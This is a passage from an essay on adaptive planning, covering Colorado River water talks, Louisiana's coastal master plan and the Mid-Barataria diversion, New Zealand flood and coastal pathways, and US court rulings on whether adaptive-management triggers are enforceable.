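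This is mainly a dispute about the compact and fairness. Both sides accept that the river is shrinking, and more simulations of its flow won't resolve whose loss should count first. They do disagree about one part of the analysis. Arizona and Nevada say the government paid too little attention to how cuts would harm their economies.

Arizona has prepared to sue the Upper Basin in the Supreme Court. James Eklund, a former negotiator for Colorado, told KJZZ that such a case could last more than two decades and would not produce a plan for managing the river. Nevada's negotiator was more hopeful about the talks and said the states were "maybe 70%" of the way to a deal.

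Agreement is difficult even within a single state. Arizona, California and Nevada have proposed to spread the cuts among themselves so that Arizona avoids the worst of them. California would cut 440,000 acre-feet a year. The Metropolitan Water District, which supplies 19 million people in southern California, had expected to make half of that cut and leave the rest to farm districts. It offered to pay the districts, but they have not accepted, according to KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026).

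In late November the three states sent the federal government a draft anyway. KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026) reports that the Imperial Irrigation District, a farm district that uses more of the river than anyone else and has strong legal rights to it, is not part of the deal. Metropolitan may have to provide most or all of California's share, and its board had not approved that by early December. The plan should take effect on 1 January 2027, though Arizona's negotiator thinks the states could settle some details later.

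Imperial has saved water on other terms. In November its board continued a programme that could save about 160,000 acre-feet in 2026, and in the past Imperial has left water in Lake Mead in return for federal payments. But federal spending on conservation in the basin fell from $675 million in the 18 months before the Trump administration took office to $200 million in the 18 months after, according to a report described in KJZZ's *Spending on Colorado River water conservation down by 70% under Trump administration* (2026). Conservation was the measure the 2012 study found useful in nearly every future.

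### Choosing projects for the Louisiana coast

Louisiana has lost about 2,000 square miles of coastal land since the 1930s. The Mississippi built that land by flooding and leaving mud behind, but levees now keep the river in its channel. Canals dug for oil and gas have broken up the marshes, the ground is sinking and the sea is rising. After hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the state created the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority and required it to write a master plan. The first appeared in 2007, and new editions followed in 2012, 2017 and 2023. The legislature has since lengthened the interval from five years to six, so the next edition is due in 2029.

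Each of the last three plans assumes a budget of about $50 billion over 50 years. Planners choose projects mainly by how much land each would build or preserve and how much flood damage it would prevent. Both measures give planners a direction to pursue, but the plan doesn't define a finished coast.

The planners simulate the coast with and without each candidate project, under more and less favourable assumptions about sea level and sinking land, and count the difference as the project's benefit. For the 2012 plan, RAND built a planning tool that compared nearly 400 candidates and searched for the combination that would achieve the most with the available money, river water and sediment. The planners discussed the results with the public and with fishing, shipping and other interests, then adjusted the combination and ended up with 109 projects.

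A search over combinations can produce a different result from a ranking of individual projects. In this invented example, the state has $100 million to spend on new land:

| Project | Cost | Land after 50 years | Land per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | 12 km² | 2.0 km² |
| B | $50 million | 9 km² | 1.8 km² |
| C | $50 million | 8 km² | 1.6 km² |

Project A gives the best value, but a state that builds it can't afford either of the others. B and C together use the whole budget and produce 17 km², compared with 12 km² for A.

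The planners also have to decide how much weight to give the near future. Dredgers can create a marsh within a year or two by pumping mud into open water, but it then sinks and erodes. A diversion, which is a gated channel that lets river water and mud through the levee, builds land slowly at first and can continue for decades. A planner who counts only the land that exists after 20 years will favour dredging more than one who counts the land after 50. The planning tool let officials see how the list changed with the weights, but they still had to decide how much each generation's land mattered.

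The planners applied RDM more loosely here than the Colorado studies did. They tested individual projects in a few scenarios rather than thousands of futures, partly because simulating a coast in detail takes so much computing time. But they had a budget and an agency to spend it, so their analysis led to construction much more directly than the 2012 study of the river did.

### The Mid-Barataria diversion

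The largest project to come out of this process was the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion. Engineers would cut through the Mississippi's west bank levee south of New Orleans and send up to 75,000 cubic feet of water a second into the Barataria Basin, where land loss has been especially severe. The planners selected a diversion there in 2012, then kept and enlarged it in 2017.

The Army Corps of Engineers published its final environmental review in September 2022 and issued a permit that December. It expected the basin to have about 21 square miles more land after 50 years with the diversion than without it. It also expected that fresh water would kill oysters, drive away brown shrimp and probably destroy much of the local bottlenose dolphin population, and that some communities outside the levees would flood more. The state set aside more than $300 million to compensate for such effects, and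 Congress had already ordered a waiver of the law that protects marine mammals.

Most of the money came from the settlement over BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The federal and state officials in charge of that money approved more than $2 billion for the diversion, whose total cost was then nearly $3 billion. Work began in August 2023 under Governor John Bel Edwards. Plaquemines Parish, where the site lies, sued to stop it, and much of the construction soon halted.

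Jeff Landry, who became governor in January 2024, argued that the diversion cost too much and would destroy the oyster and shrimp fisheries and a way of life that depended on them. In April 2025 the Corps suspended the permit, partly over information it said the state should have disclosed earlier. The state cancelled the project on 17 July 2025, citing rising costs, the lawsuits and problems with the permit. By then it had spent more than $500 million.

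Supporters of the diversion, including national and local conservation groups, replied that the state was abandoning years of research and its best chance of using the river to rebuild land. They argued that a coast maintained only by dredging would have to be dredged forever. The state said it would consider a smaller diversion nearby and build more marsh by dredging.

The state could not recover the $500 million it had already spent, so that money was not a reason to finish. The relevant question was whether the remaining cost, roughly $2.5 billion, would achieve more if spent elsewhere. Finishing would have cost about $120 million for each of the 21 square miles. Dredging might create land more cheaply at first, but the state would have to keep replacing that land. Rerunning the selection process with the higher cost could have quantified this tradeoff. The natural time to do so was the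 next revision of the plan, which was four years away when the state cancelled the project.

### Vague goals or weak commitments?

The goal for the Colorado's reservoirs was clear, since anyone can compare the level of Lake Powell with 3,500 feet. It did not specify whose water should keep the lake there, but a more precise goal would not have produced an agreement. If a negotiator had proposed exact shares at the start, each state could have calculated its loss and objected sooner. Getting the parties to commit was harder. The 2007 rules bound them only until 2026, the Upper Basin made no binding promise to use less, and the federal government cut the spending that had persuaded farmers to take part.

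RDM might still have helped more if analysts had tested larger cuts in the Upper Basin, or scored every option by the largest loss that any one state would bear. Negotiators would then have known what each compromise would make the states give up. But a state with strong legal rights can know this and still prefer to wait for a court to rule.

Louisiana's goals were also clear enough to rank projects, and the planners knew in advance who would lose. They considered the oyster catch separately from their two main measures. An opponent could fairly say that different measures would have made the diversion look worse, but that is a complaint about what the planners valued, and people could make it only because the planners had been specific.

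Weak commitment fits the facts better. The diversion had a permit, money from a legal settlement, and a place in a plan that the legislature had approved. The state selected it under Bobby Jindal, a Republican, and began building it under Edwards, a Democrat, but Landry, a Republican, could still stop it. The Dutch have a permanent fund and a legal flood standard, but even their law only requires dikes to meet the standard and doesn't guarantee any particular barrier. A similar law in Louisiana might set a minimum area of marsh and require a governor who cancelled one project to replace the land it would have built.

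There is a case for letting governors cancel projects, because planners can't adapt if every project is irreversible. A tripling of costs or new evidence of harm would be a good reason to stop, and adaptive planners usually try to name such reasons beforehand. The state could have set a maximum cost per square mile, for example, above which it would reassess the diversion. Without such a limit, outsiders could not easily tell whether Landry was responding to new information or just weighing the fisheries more heavily than Edwards had.

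Politics also affects which projects are robust. Suppose each new governor has a 20% chance of cancelling any unfinished project. A project that has to survive two changes of governor then has a 64% chance of completion. If the state instead builds ten small marshes one after another, a new governor can cancel only the ones that aren't finished. A planner who included this risk would give slow projects a lower score, perhaps low enough to rule out the diversions that would do most for the coast after 50 years. Louisiana varied the sea level and the rate at which the land sinks in its simulations, but assumed that it would finish the projects it started.

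## Flood and coastal planning in New Zealand

In New Zealand, councils have applied DAPP to single rivers and short stretches of coast, where the people affected by a decision can help make it. Dutch national law sets how safe the dikes must be, but New Zealand's residents, Māori communities and councils have had to work out for themselves how much flooding is too much and who should pay to prevent it.

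### A game for officials

In 2011 the Greater Wellington Regional Council was preparing to complete a flood protection scheme on the Hutt River. It asked researchers at Victoria University of Wellington how to allow for climate change. The researchers introduced council staff to the Sustainable Delta game, a simulation from Deltares in which players make decisions about water over many decades without knowing how the climate will change.

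*What it took to catalyse uptake of dynamic adaptive pathways planning* (Lawrence and Haasnoot, 2016) divides the process into four phases over four years. The researchers first interested the officials by presenting the science as a change in flood risk. They then ran the game and helped staff try DAPP on a real problem, and finally the council adopted it. Lawrence and Haasnoot give much of the credit to a "knowledge broker", someone who carries ideas from researchers to officials. Theirs is an insiders' account, since Haasnoot helped to develop DAPP and Lawrence has led research on it in New Zealand. It explains how officials came to adopt the method, but not whether they made better decisions with it.

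The Ministry for the Environment recommended DAPP to councils in its coastal guidance of December 2017, which it updated in 2024. *From guidance to practice* (Lawrence, Bell and colleagues, 2019) describes how the ministry was revising the guidance for the 2017 version while councils in Hawke's Bay, on the east coast, were preparing their own strategy. Some of the same researchers worked on both. The ministry published the guidance two months before the Hawke's Bay councils' joint committee endorsed its first pathways, so it was recommending the method before anyone knew how that trial would turn out.

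### Why Hutt City paid more to act early

The Wellington council wanted to protect Hutt City for at least a century against a flood with a 1 in 440 chance of happening in any year. Even if the defences always met that standard, the chance of a larger flood during the century would be about 20%. Analysts used 48 climate projections, from 12 climate models under four emission scenarios, to estimate how often the river would flood.

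The council studied three packages of measures in detail:

- *Option 1* cost too much to carry out at once, though the council expected to need it in the long run.
- *Option 2C* began with buying property to give the river more room, and would last well into the future.
- *Option 4* spread the work out. It cost less at first, but the council would have to change course fairly soon.

The planners drew six pathways from these. As RAND's team did with Safety Valve, they calculated how likely a given climate must be to justify choosing one pathway over another. They also varied the discount rate, building costs, flood damage and date of the next review.

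The council ruled out Option 1 and asked residents about the other two. The staged option was more cost-effective, but residents overwhelmingly preferred 2C, and the council chose it. Owners near the river wanted the council to buy their property while money was available. Under the staged option, they would have waited ten years, and by then a different council might have had other priorities.

In an invented example, a council can buy land for NZ$100 million now or in ten years. At a discount rate of 4% a year, the later purchase is equivalent to spending NZ$68 million today, so waiting appears to save NZ$32 million. All ratepayers share that saving, but the burden of waiting falls on the owners, who for ten years can't tell whether to replace their roofs and may struggle to sell. An analyst who counts only the council's spending will miss this burden and recommend the delay.

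The owners had good reason to doubt a promise of later money. New Zealand councils set ten-year budgets, called long-term plans, and revise them every three years, so no council can guarantee what a later one will fund. Choosing 2C still left the later steps open. DAPP's users tend to treat such flexibility as an advantage, but in Hutt City it would have belonged to the council and left the owners unsure whether the later steps would be funded.

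The planners did not fully work out the triggers for later steps. They intended to reconsider the plan when the community no longer found the effects of flooding tolerable, or at the ten-year review, whichever came first. They had not yet decided how to measure that tolerance.

### A pathway for each stretch of coast

The Napier City, Hastings District and regional councils share responsibility for the Hawke's Bay coast between Clifton and Tangoio. Nearly 8,000 homes in Napier stand less than 1.5 metres above the high spring tide. In late 2014 the councils began a joint strategy with three Māori trusts, whose representatives sat with councillors on the committee in charge.

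Two panels of residents, Māori representatives, businesses and officials started work in January 2017 and met for eleven workshops. They compared six possible pathways for each of nine priority areas, according to Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy*. These are some of the pathways they recommended, as revised in 2021:

| Place | First 20 years | Years 20–50 | Years 50–100 |
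|---|---|---|---|
| Clifton | Present measures | Sea wall | Managed retreat |
| Te Awanga | Beach renourishment and groynes | Beach renourishment and groynes | Beach renourishment and groynes |
| Haumoana | Beach renourishment and groynes | Beach renourishment and groynes | Managed retreat |
| Pandora | Present measures | Storm surge barrier | Storm surge barrier |

Renourishment means adding sand or gravel to a beach. Groynes are barriers that run out from the shore and trap this sediment. Managed retreat means moving people and buildings away.

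Officials found that residents could discuss retreat more easily when it was 50 years off. The long horizon let communities "let their guard down a bit", according to the Ministry for the Environment and Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Challenges with implementing the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120* (2020). So the panels could agree on groynes at Haumoana without anyone having to leave. But a family buying a house there still doesn't know when it might have to leave, or who would compensate it. Tonkin & Taylor's *Hawke's Bay Coastal Strategy* (2022), a study of the costs of retreat, notes that the law doesn't oblige councils to buy threatened property.

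### Turning "intolerable" into a number

The councils then had to set the coast's tipping points, which they called adaptation thresholds. A 2021 literature review found no case in which planners had developed and used a full set of signals, triggers and thresholds for natural hazards. Traverse Environmental's *Adaptation Thresholds Development Report* (2022) describes how the Hawke's Bay planners developed their thresholds.

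Residents first listed what erosion and flooding could do to them. Council engineers and emergency staff did the same exercise separately, without seeing the residents' answers. The planners kept a proposed threshold only if coastal hazards would be the cause and someone could collect the data. In two more workshops, residents commented on the wording and numbers, and a group made up mainly of senior council staff adopted the final list. Some of the thresholds for the whole coast depend on people's judgement much more than others do:

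| Threshold | Whose judgement it depends on |
|---|---|
| Flooding cuts off an essential service to most of the community for at least 48 hours, more than once in five years | Mostly a matter of record |
| Authorities declare a civil defence emergency more than once in ten years | The officials who declare it |
| Half of properties can't get building insurance for coastal hazards | Insurers |
| Half of the community thinks it has permanently lost an amenity | Residents |
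| Half of the community reports "property purgatory" | Residents |

*Property purgatory* is the position of owners who have suffered or foresee damage to their property and don't know whether they will ever recover their losses. It is an unusual threshold for a flood plan, because owners can reach it before the sea has damaged any houses. Leaving a street's future undecided can put owners in this position, and a firm offer to buy their homes could end it even while the sea keeps rising. In effect, the planners limited how much harm to owners they would accept to keep options open. The threshold might have supported the Hutt owners' case for early purchase of their homes.

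The opinion thresholds can also be unfair to people outside the street. Owners who expect other ratepayers to help pay for a sea wall have a reason to report purgatory, while inland ratepayers who would share the cost aren't counted. But a threshold in centimetres wouldn't be neutral either, because someone would have to choose the number.

Thresholds that count events are unreliable over short periods, like the flood counts that Haasnoot and colleagues criticised. Suppose flooding cuts off a place's water supply for two days in three years out of ten, on average. That exceeds the threshold of once in five years. But if the years are independent, the chance of seeing two or more such years in any five is only 47%, so the authorities could easily record one flood and conclude that the place was still within the limit. Another threshold, any serious injury or death from coastal flooding or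 erosion, cannot serve as a warning.

Planners therefore need to set triggers well before the thresholds. Traverse Environmental estimates that adding gravel takes months to arrange, a shoreline structure takes years, and retreat takes at least ten years. The right trigger for Haumoana depends on whether the next step is more gravel or moving the village, and the plan deliberately leaves that choice open. If planners assume it will be gravel, they may set the trigger too late for retreat.

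The largest gap in the thresholds is that, as Traverse Environmental acknowledges, they do not reflect the views of tangata whenua, the Māori people who belong to the area. Traverse says the list needs their involvement and testing with the wider public to be legitimate. Māori trusts had seats on the committee, and the panels considered an assessment of cultural values, but neither gave Māori communities a part in setting the thresholds. The loss of a burial ground, for example, might matter more to a community than two days without power, but no threshold on the list measures it directly. Hawke's Bay Regional Council says three frameworks of cultural values are still in development with the trusts.

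According to Kāpiti Coast District Council's *How will coastal hazards affect you?*, a panel of iwi (tribal) partners and community representatives on the Kāpiti coast, north of Wellington, published optional draft thresholds for public comment alongside its pathways. Including Māori partners on the panel that proposes the thresholds is better than asking for their views afterwards, though it can't guarantee agreement.

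### Who should pay?

In 2016 engineers estimated that the Hawke's Bay works would cost NZ$130–285 million over a century. The councils agreed early on that the people who benefit most should pay most, but found this hard to apply.

At Whakarire Avenue in Napier, a NZ$2.4 million rock barrier would mainly protect 12 properties. Officials calculated that the owners should pay 97% and the public 3%. The owners objected, and councillors reversed the shares, cutting the average owner's bill from about NZ$194,000 to NZ$6,000. Some owners might well have been unable to afford the original bill, but the ministry's case study suggests that councillors often treat unwillingness to pay as inability. If councillors move the cost to general rates, the local property tax, other people may be unable to afford those too, and the project can stall.

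The councils also disagreed about which of them should collect the public share. In 2019 their joint committee agreed in principle to start a fund. Each ratepayer would pay NZ$15 a year through the regional council and NZ$15 through the city or district council. The regional council charges much less in rates, so NZ$15 would have raised its rates by almost 10%, and its members didn't want to defend that to voters.

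Both sides had practical arguments. The regional council already runs flood schemes and controls building in the sea. The city and district councils own the roads and pipes that a sea wall would protect. National law gives both levels a role in managing hazards, on the assumption that they will agree on how to divide the work.

An independent review in 2021 found that the regional council was best placed to lead the coastal strategy and collect the money for it (Fuller, 2021, *Hawke's Bay Regional Council best placed to lead coastal strategy, report finds*). All three councils supported the review's findings in principle. The joint committee adopted a draft strategy in August 2024, handed it to the regional council, and stopped meeting.

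### Past the trigger points

According to the NZ Herald, the strategy warns that Haumoana, Te Awanga, Westshore and Bay View have already passed the "trigger points" for action and need protection as soon as possible. Capital works for the four places could cost more than NZ$34.2 million. The strategy recommends that homeowners in the affected areas pay 70% of that (about NZ$24 million), district ratepayers 25% and the whole region 5%.

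The regional council did not put the strategy in its budget. Cyclone Gabrielle had devastated the region in February 2023, and the council wanted to know what people could still afford. In 2025 it set up focus groups in the four places and reopened the discussion of options. Residents still disagreed. Scoop's *Communities Have Told Regional Council What Matters Most* reports that some wanted to defend the coast at all costs and others preferred retreat or natural processes. The council's survey on funding in early 2026 received just over 200 responses.

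By mid-2026 the strategy was still a proposal. Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *What happens next* explains that a reference group of residents will make recommendations, which the council will consider for its next long-term plan, due in 2027. If the council funds the works then, nine years will have passed since the joint committee endorsed the panels' pathways, almost half the length of the pathways' first stage. Meanwhile, the councils have added gravel and sand at Westshore, repaired beaches after storms and built several rock barriers, including the one at Whakarire Avenue.

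Hawke's Bay Regional Council has a reasonable case for asking residents again. The cyclone changed what people could pay, and a strategy that residents reject at the formal consultation would have to start over. In announcing the survey, the council defended adaptive planning as a way of keeping options open while acting now. But adaptive planners wait because a trigger is still some way off, whereas here the trigger points had passed and the main reason for waiting was that nobody had agreed to pay.

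Residents of Haumoana and Te Awanga compare themselves with people along the rivers. *River flooding v ocean flooding* (Hall, 2026) puts spending on river flood protection since the cyclone at more than NZ$250 million. *Hawke's Bay council records biggest capital programme* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the regional council spent NZ$58 million on flood resilience in the 2025–26 financial year alone. That is more than the estimated minimum cost for all four coastal places. The river schemes protect a large plain with two cities on it, so the difference doesn't prove that the coast deserves more, but it is consistent with the officials' remark that nobody argues about who leads on river floods. A focus group of 12 local residents, which spent a year studying the council's proposals, told 1News (2026) that it wanted urgent protection and fair funding, and was concentrating on the next 20 years.

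After the cyclone, officials decided what was intolerable in a different way. They assigned places to Category 3 if nothing could reduce the risk to life to an acceptable level, and judged homes there unsafe to rebuild. Category 3 included two marae, the communal centres of Māori communities. In April 2026 the government approved NZ$27.6 million to rebuild them elsewhere (New Zealand Government, *Investment strengthens resilience for two Tākitimu marae*, 2026). The trustees had signed a funding agreement, and those of Petāne Marae had chosen their new site. These communities got a funded decision about three years after the flood, while people at Haumoana, whose plan was meant to prompt action before a disaster, have waited longer.

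### Ten years of practice

*Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), a review of the method's first decade in New Zealand, starts from an "implementation gap" in which people know what climate change is likely to do but rarely act before it happens. The successes it lists are mostly in planning. Councils have used pathways in many settings, and researchers have improved the design of triggers, ways to stage retreat, and games for decision-makers. These are real advances in method, but they aren't evidence that fewer homes will flood. The review also finds that Māori knowledge and values have informed some of the work, but that large opportunities remain.

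Ryan, Owen and colleagues (2022) are similarly cautious about community panels. In *Formulating a 100-year strategy for managing coastal hazard risk*, they note little evidence, in New Zealand or elsewhere, that such processes truly change business as usual.

Some of the obstacles are legal. Hawke's Bay officials said in 2020 that changing a land-use plan could take seven to ten years, by which time the data behind the change might be out of date. A single objector had held up a rock wall at Clifton that the rest of the community supported. Budgets gave little detail beyond three years, and national coastal policy discouraged the hard structures that residents wanted. The councils also feared that developers would sue them for restricting building behind new defences. In Hutt City, the regional council recommended rules for new buildings in 1996, but the city council, which controls land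 use, never fully adopted them.

In 2024 New Zealand had no law specifically requiring councils to adapt and no funding system, and a planned Climate Change Adaptation Act was running late, according to the Climate Change Commission's *Local Government and Institutional Arrangements*. After a 2023 symposium on the decade's work, *A decade of dynamic adaptive decision making tools in Aotearoa New Zealand*, from Resilience to Nature's Challenges, had called for urgent attention to governance and funding, and for councils to involve Māori communities from the start.

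The Hawke's Bay officials discussed giving triggers legal force as one remedy. A council would agree on new rules in advance, and they would take effect automatically, or after a shortened process, once the trigger was reached. Residents would have fewer rights to object then because they had already taken part in setting the trigger. This could save years of lead time and make it harder for a later council to back out. It would also bind people who weren't on the panel, including those who move to the area later and the Māori communities whose views are still missing from the Hawke's Bay thresholds.

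## American court rulings on adaptive management

Officials in Hawke's Bay only discussed giving triggers legal force. In the United States, environmental groups have sued agencies over plans whose triggers had too little legal force, and judges have had to decide what such plans must require people to do.

The plans used *adaptive management*, which the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed in the 1970s and 1980s for fisheries, forests and other natural resources. Managers treat a policy as an experiment, predicting its effects, monitoring what happens and adjusting the policy. If they don't know how much fishing a lake can sustain, for example, they might open one lake to fishing, close a similar one and compare the two. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, define the core of the method as repeatedly adjusting measures to new circumstances,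 or to new information about how well earlier measures worked. Adaptive managers may wait for results before choosing later measures, whereas planners who use DAPP map those measures in advance.

American agencies have mostly kept the monitoring that adaptive management calls for but dropped the experiments. Ruhl (2011) found that federal rules repeatedly praised "learning while doing", which he thought sounded like "contingency planning on steroids". Nie, a professor of natural resources policy, and a colleague reviewed the triggers that agencies use and also concluded that most of the plans were closer to contingency planning than to experiments.

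### Approving a project before the facts are in

Agencies had a legal reason to adopt adaptive management. The Endangered Species Act requires them to ensure that their projects are not likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. Before going ahead, an agency usually consults the Fish and Wildlife Service, which assesses the project in a "biological opinion". If the Service finds no jeopardy, it sets a limit on how many animals the project may harm, and the work can proceed.

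The Service has to give its opinion before anyone knows how the animals will respond. Adaptive management lets it approve the project on the understanding that officials will watch the species and correct any harm. That can be sensible, but the Service can also use it to postpone a difficult finding. Fischman and Ruhl (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, warn agencies against using the method to dodge burdensome procedures, legal standards and arguments with the public.

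### The delta smelt

The delta smelt is a small fish that lives only in the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta in California. Two of the world's largest water projects, one federal and one state, pump water out of the Delta. The pumps draw in smelt, which don't survive even when staff catch them on screens and truck them elsewhere. A population index based on autumn trawls fell from 863 in 1999 to 74 in 2004, the lowest on record.

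The agencies planned to take more water, including twice as much from the American River. In February 2005 the Service concluded that the projects would harm the smelt, but that protective measures would avoid or minimise the harm. Its main new measure was an adaptive plan called the Delta Smelt Risk Assessment Matrix, which worked as follows:

1. Staff tracked six indicators: the previous autumn's fish count, the position of the boundary between fresh and salt water, the likely length of the spawning season, the presence of spawning females, how close the fish were to the pumps, and how many the pumps had caught.
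2. If any indicator reached its trigger value, a working group from six agencies decided whether to meet.
3. If the group met, it decided whether to recommend less pumping, more river flow, or a change to the Delta's barriers or gates.
4. A management team considered the recommendation. It had to respond, but it could say no.

Environmental and fishing groups sued, and in May 2007 federal judge Oliver Wanger ruled in their favour on the matrix in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne*. He required protective measures to be "reasonably specific, certain to occur, and capable of implementation", with deadlines or other enforceable obligations. This wording came from a 2002 ruling about Fort Huachuca, an army base in Arizona where groundwater pumping threatened a river. The Service had relied on a list of water-saving measures that the Army might take, which the judge in that case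 called "merely suggestions". The list didn't specify which measures the Army would take, by when, or how much water they should save.

California's water department argued that the smelt plan was mandatory, because the Service had written that the working group "will" decide whether to meet. Wanger agreed that officials had to follow the process, but found that nothing in it required them to protect the fish. He described the matrix as "in substance an organizational flow chart". It had indicators, trigger values and a list of possible measures, but no rule that a particular reading, or even all six together, would lead to one of those measures.

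The plan guaranteed little, and in the Service's own worst case it would make no difference. The Service was confident that the matrix would help, but admitted that the number of fish caught might still exceed the model's median forecast up to 50% of the time. That forecast assumed no action under the matrix, so if the model was right, catches would exceed the median half the time even without the plan.

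The water department also offered evidence that the matrix was working. Officials had taken two protective actions in 2005 and planned a third, which a wet winter made unnecessary. Wanger excluded this evidence because it postdated the Service's decision. His ruling therefore concerns what the plan required officials to do, and doesn't show that they neglected the fish.

Wanger would not let the agencies decide whether to act, but he was willing to trust them to find the means. The environmental groups complained that some of the water for protecting smelt would come from programmes without guaranteed funding. He rejected this argument, partly because the projects could use their own water if the programmes ran out.

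### Bears and pine seeds

Four years later, a federal appeals court applied the smelt ruling to the grizzly bears around Yellowstone National Park. The Service had listed the bears as threatened in 1975, when there were between 136 and 312. By 2006 there were more than 500. The Service took them off the list in March 2007, and an environmental group sued. Because the court decided several appeals together, its ruling appears both as *Greater Yellowstone Coalition, Inc. v. Servheen* and as *Greater Yellowstone Coalition v. Wyoming* (2011).

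The bears fatten for the winter on the seeds of whitebark pines, which beetles and a fungal disease were killing. When seeds are scarce, the bears roam more widely and meet more people. In one study the court cited, people killed 1.9 times as many bears in years when the bears ate few seeds. The Service replied that the population had grown through good and bad seed years, but its data on growth ended in 2002, when the beetle epidemic was just beginning.

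It also relied on adaptive management. Scientists would watch the bears and their food, and if the loss of food seemed to threaten the population, they would recommend "appropriate management responses" or ask the Service to list the bears again. All three judges found this inadequate. They wanted "more specific management responses, tied to more specific triggering criteria", and cited the smelt ruling. They also refused to count relisting as a safeguard, since the Service can't show that a species is safe by promising to protect it once it's in danger. The Service had suggested planting more pines, but the beetles could kill those too, and the trees would take time to mature. As with a dike, a response that begins only after the decline could come too late.

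The judges split two to one on another part of the plan. The agencies had set numerical standards for the recovered population, including:

- more than 500 bears in total
- females with cubs in at least 16 of 18 districts over a six-year period
- deaths of no more than 9% of adult females in a year, a limit they must not exceed two years running
- at least as much undisturbed habitat in the core area as in 1998

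The majority accepted these standards as adequate protection because officials had written the population standards into the national parks' rules and were going to write the habitat standards into the forest plans. The park and forest services manage 98% of the core area and have to obey their own rules.

Judge Sidney Thomas disagreed, pointing out that if too many bears die, the plan leads only to a review and a committee meeting. He wrote that "Good intentions are not rules of law." His objection resembles Wanger's criticism of the smelt plan. But the limits on bear deaths do have one practical effect, because officials must stay within them when they kill or remove troublesome bears. Under the smelt plan, reaching a trigger did not restrict the pumps at all.

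### A gas field in Wyoming

Agencies have also won such cases. In March 2007 the Bureau of Land Management approved the Atlantic Rim gas project, which covers more than 270,000 acres of southern Wyoming (Sentelle, 2010). Environmental groups challenged the approval and the drilling permits that followed. A trial court upheld both and found that the Bureau's reliance on adaptive management to limit the damage was not arbitrary, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2009). The groups lost their appeal in July 2010.

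Part of the explanation is that the groups relied on different laws. One was the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an agency to take a "hard look" at a project's effects and consider alternatives, but allows it to approve a harmful project. An agency can satisfy that law by honestly stating what it doesn't know and how it will monitor the effects. The groups also relied on a federal land law that limits the damage itself, but it forbids only "unnecessary or undue degradation", according to ELR's summary of a 2011 case over another Wyoming gas field. That is a looser requirement than ensuring a species' survival, so the Bureau's victory doesn't mean that a different court would have upheld the smelt plan.

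### What makes a commitment enforceable?

The plans that judges assessed under the Endangered Species Act differ most in what officials had to do once something went wrong:

| Plan | What would prompt a response | What officials then had to do | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Huachuca | Nothing specified | Choose from a list of measures, with no amounts or dates | Rejected |
| Delta smelt | Any of six trigger values | Consider meeting, and respond to any recommendation | Rejected |
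| Grizzlies, loss of pines | Scientists linking a rise in bear deaths to food loss | Consider "appropriate" responses | Rejected |
| Grizzlies, numbers and habitat | Breach of a numerical standard | Follow the standards in park and forest rules, and review the breach | Accepted, 2–1 |

None of these judges asked an agency to describe the final state of the river or the forest. An agency can leave that open if its plan sets a measurable objective, specifies which measurements trigger action, and obliges someone to act. The last two rows of the table suggest that an agency can also meet this test with a binding standard instead of a binding response. The bear plan bound the parks to limits on bear deaths without prescribing what they should do in a bad year.

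One way to apply the test is to imagine officials who follow a plan to the letter but do as little as it allows. Under the smelt matrix, they could have read every indicator, held every meeting and rejected every recommendation. The plan therefore lacked accountability. People could check whether an indicator had reached its trigger, but they couldn't accuse officials who ignored it of breaking the plan. The Hawke's Bay coastal strategy has the same gap, since four places have passed their trigger points without anyone breaking a rule.

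Even with enforceable standards, planners need good judgement about what to monitor. The bear plan had precise standards for threats that officials knew about in the 1990s, but didn't specifically discuss the loss of whitebark pines. A plan for an uncertain future probably needs both a limit on overall harm and triggers tied to specific threats. A limit on total bear deaths would detect even an unforeseen threat, but only after bears had died. A trigger based on the number of healthy pines could give earlier warning, but planners would have to think of pines first.

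In 2010 Fischman and Ruhl published what they believed was the first comprehensive survey of how adaptive management had fared in court. They concluded that even the reduced version that agencies practise can survive a legal challenge, if agencies design it with more discipline and then carry it out. Their later paper, *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, adds that courts have overturned some of these plans and demanded more rigorous analysis, often with advice on how to do better. A 2018 memo from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, also found that courts were generally open to the method and tended to uphold plans that were specific enough about monitoring and about the thresholds for particular actions.

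These rulings cover only plans that someone challenged in court, so they aren't a fair sample of how agencies write plans. The judges could enforce the test only because Congress had imposed a duty. A voluntary plan, such as an AI company's own safety policy, can fail the test without breaking any law.

### Does a binding trigger defeat the purpose?

California's water department argued that binding triggers would take away the flexibility that made the smelt plan useful. Biologists couldn't estimate the total number of smelt or explain why it varied so much from year to year. The trigger for young smelt caught at the pumps in May and June was zero, so a single fish could have disrupted the water supply if the trigger had required officials to cut pumping. The department said this trigger was only meant to make officials more alert.

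That is a good argument against attaching a drastic measure to a sensitive trigger, but not against binding triggers in general. Planners can use several levels, as in this invented version:

| Young smelt caught in a week | What managers must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Meet within two days |
| 50 | Cut pumping by 10%, or publish their reasons for choosing another measure |
| 200 | Cut pumping by 30% until the weekly catch falls below 50 |

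Managers can still use their judgement at 50 fish, but they have to explain themselves if they do nothing. Wanger similarly thought that the agencies could include some definite standards and enforceable measures without making the plan too rigid. He pointed to a conservation plan for the Natomas Basin, north of Sacramento, under which developers paid a fee for every acre they built on. This measure was already in force, but officials could change the fee and decide which land to buy for wildlife as they learned more.

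The Service wrote a new opinion on the smelt in December 2008, which used some of the old indicators more strictly. Once the water reaches 12°C, for example, managers have to keep the flow in two channels near the pumps between −1,250 and −5,000 cubic feet per second. The flow is negative because the pumps make the water run backwards. The requirement lasts until the end of June, or until the water reaches 25°C. Managers can still adjust the flow within the required range, but a temperature reading now triggers the limits.

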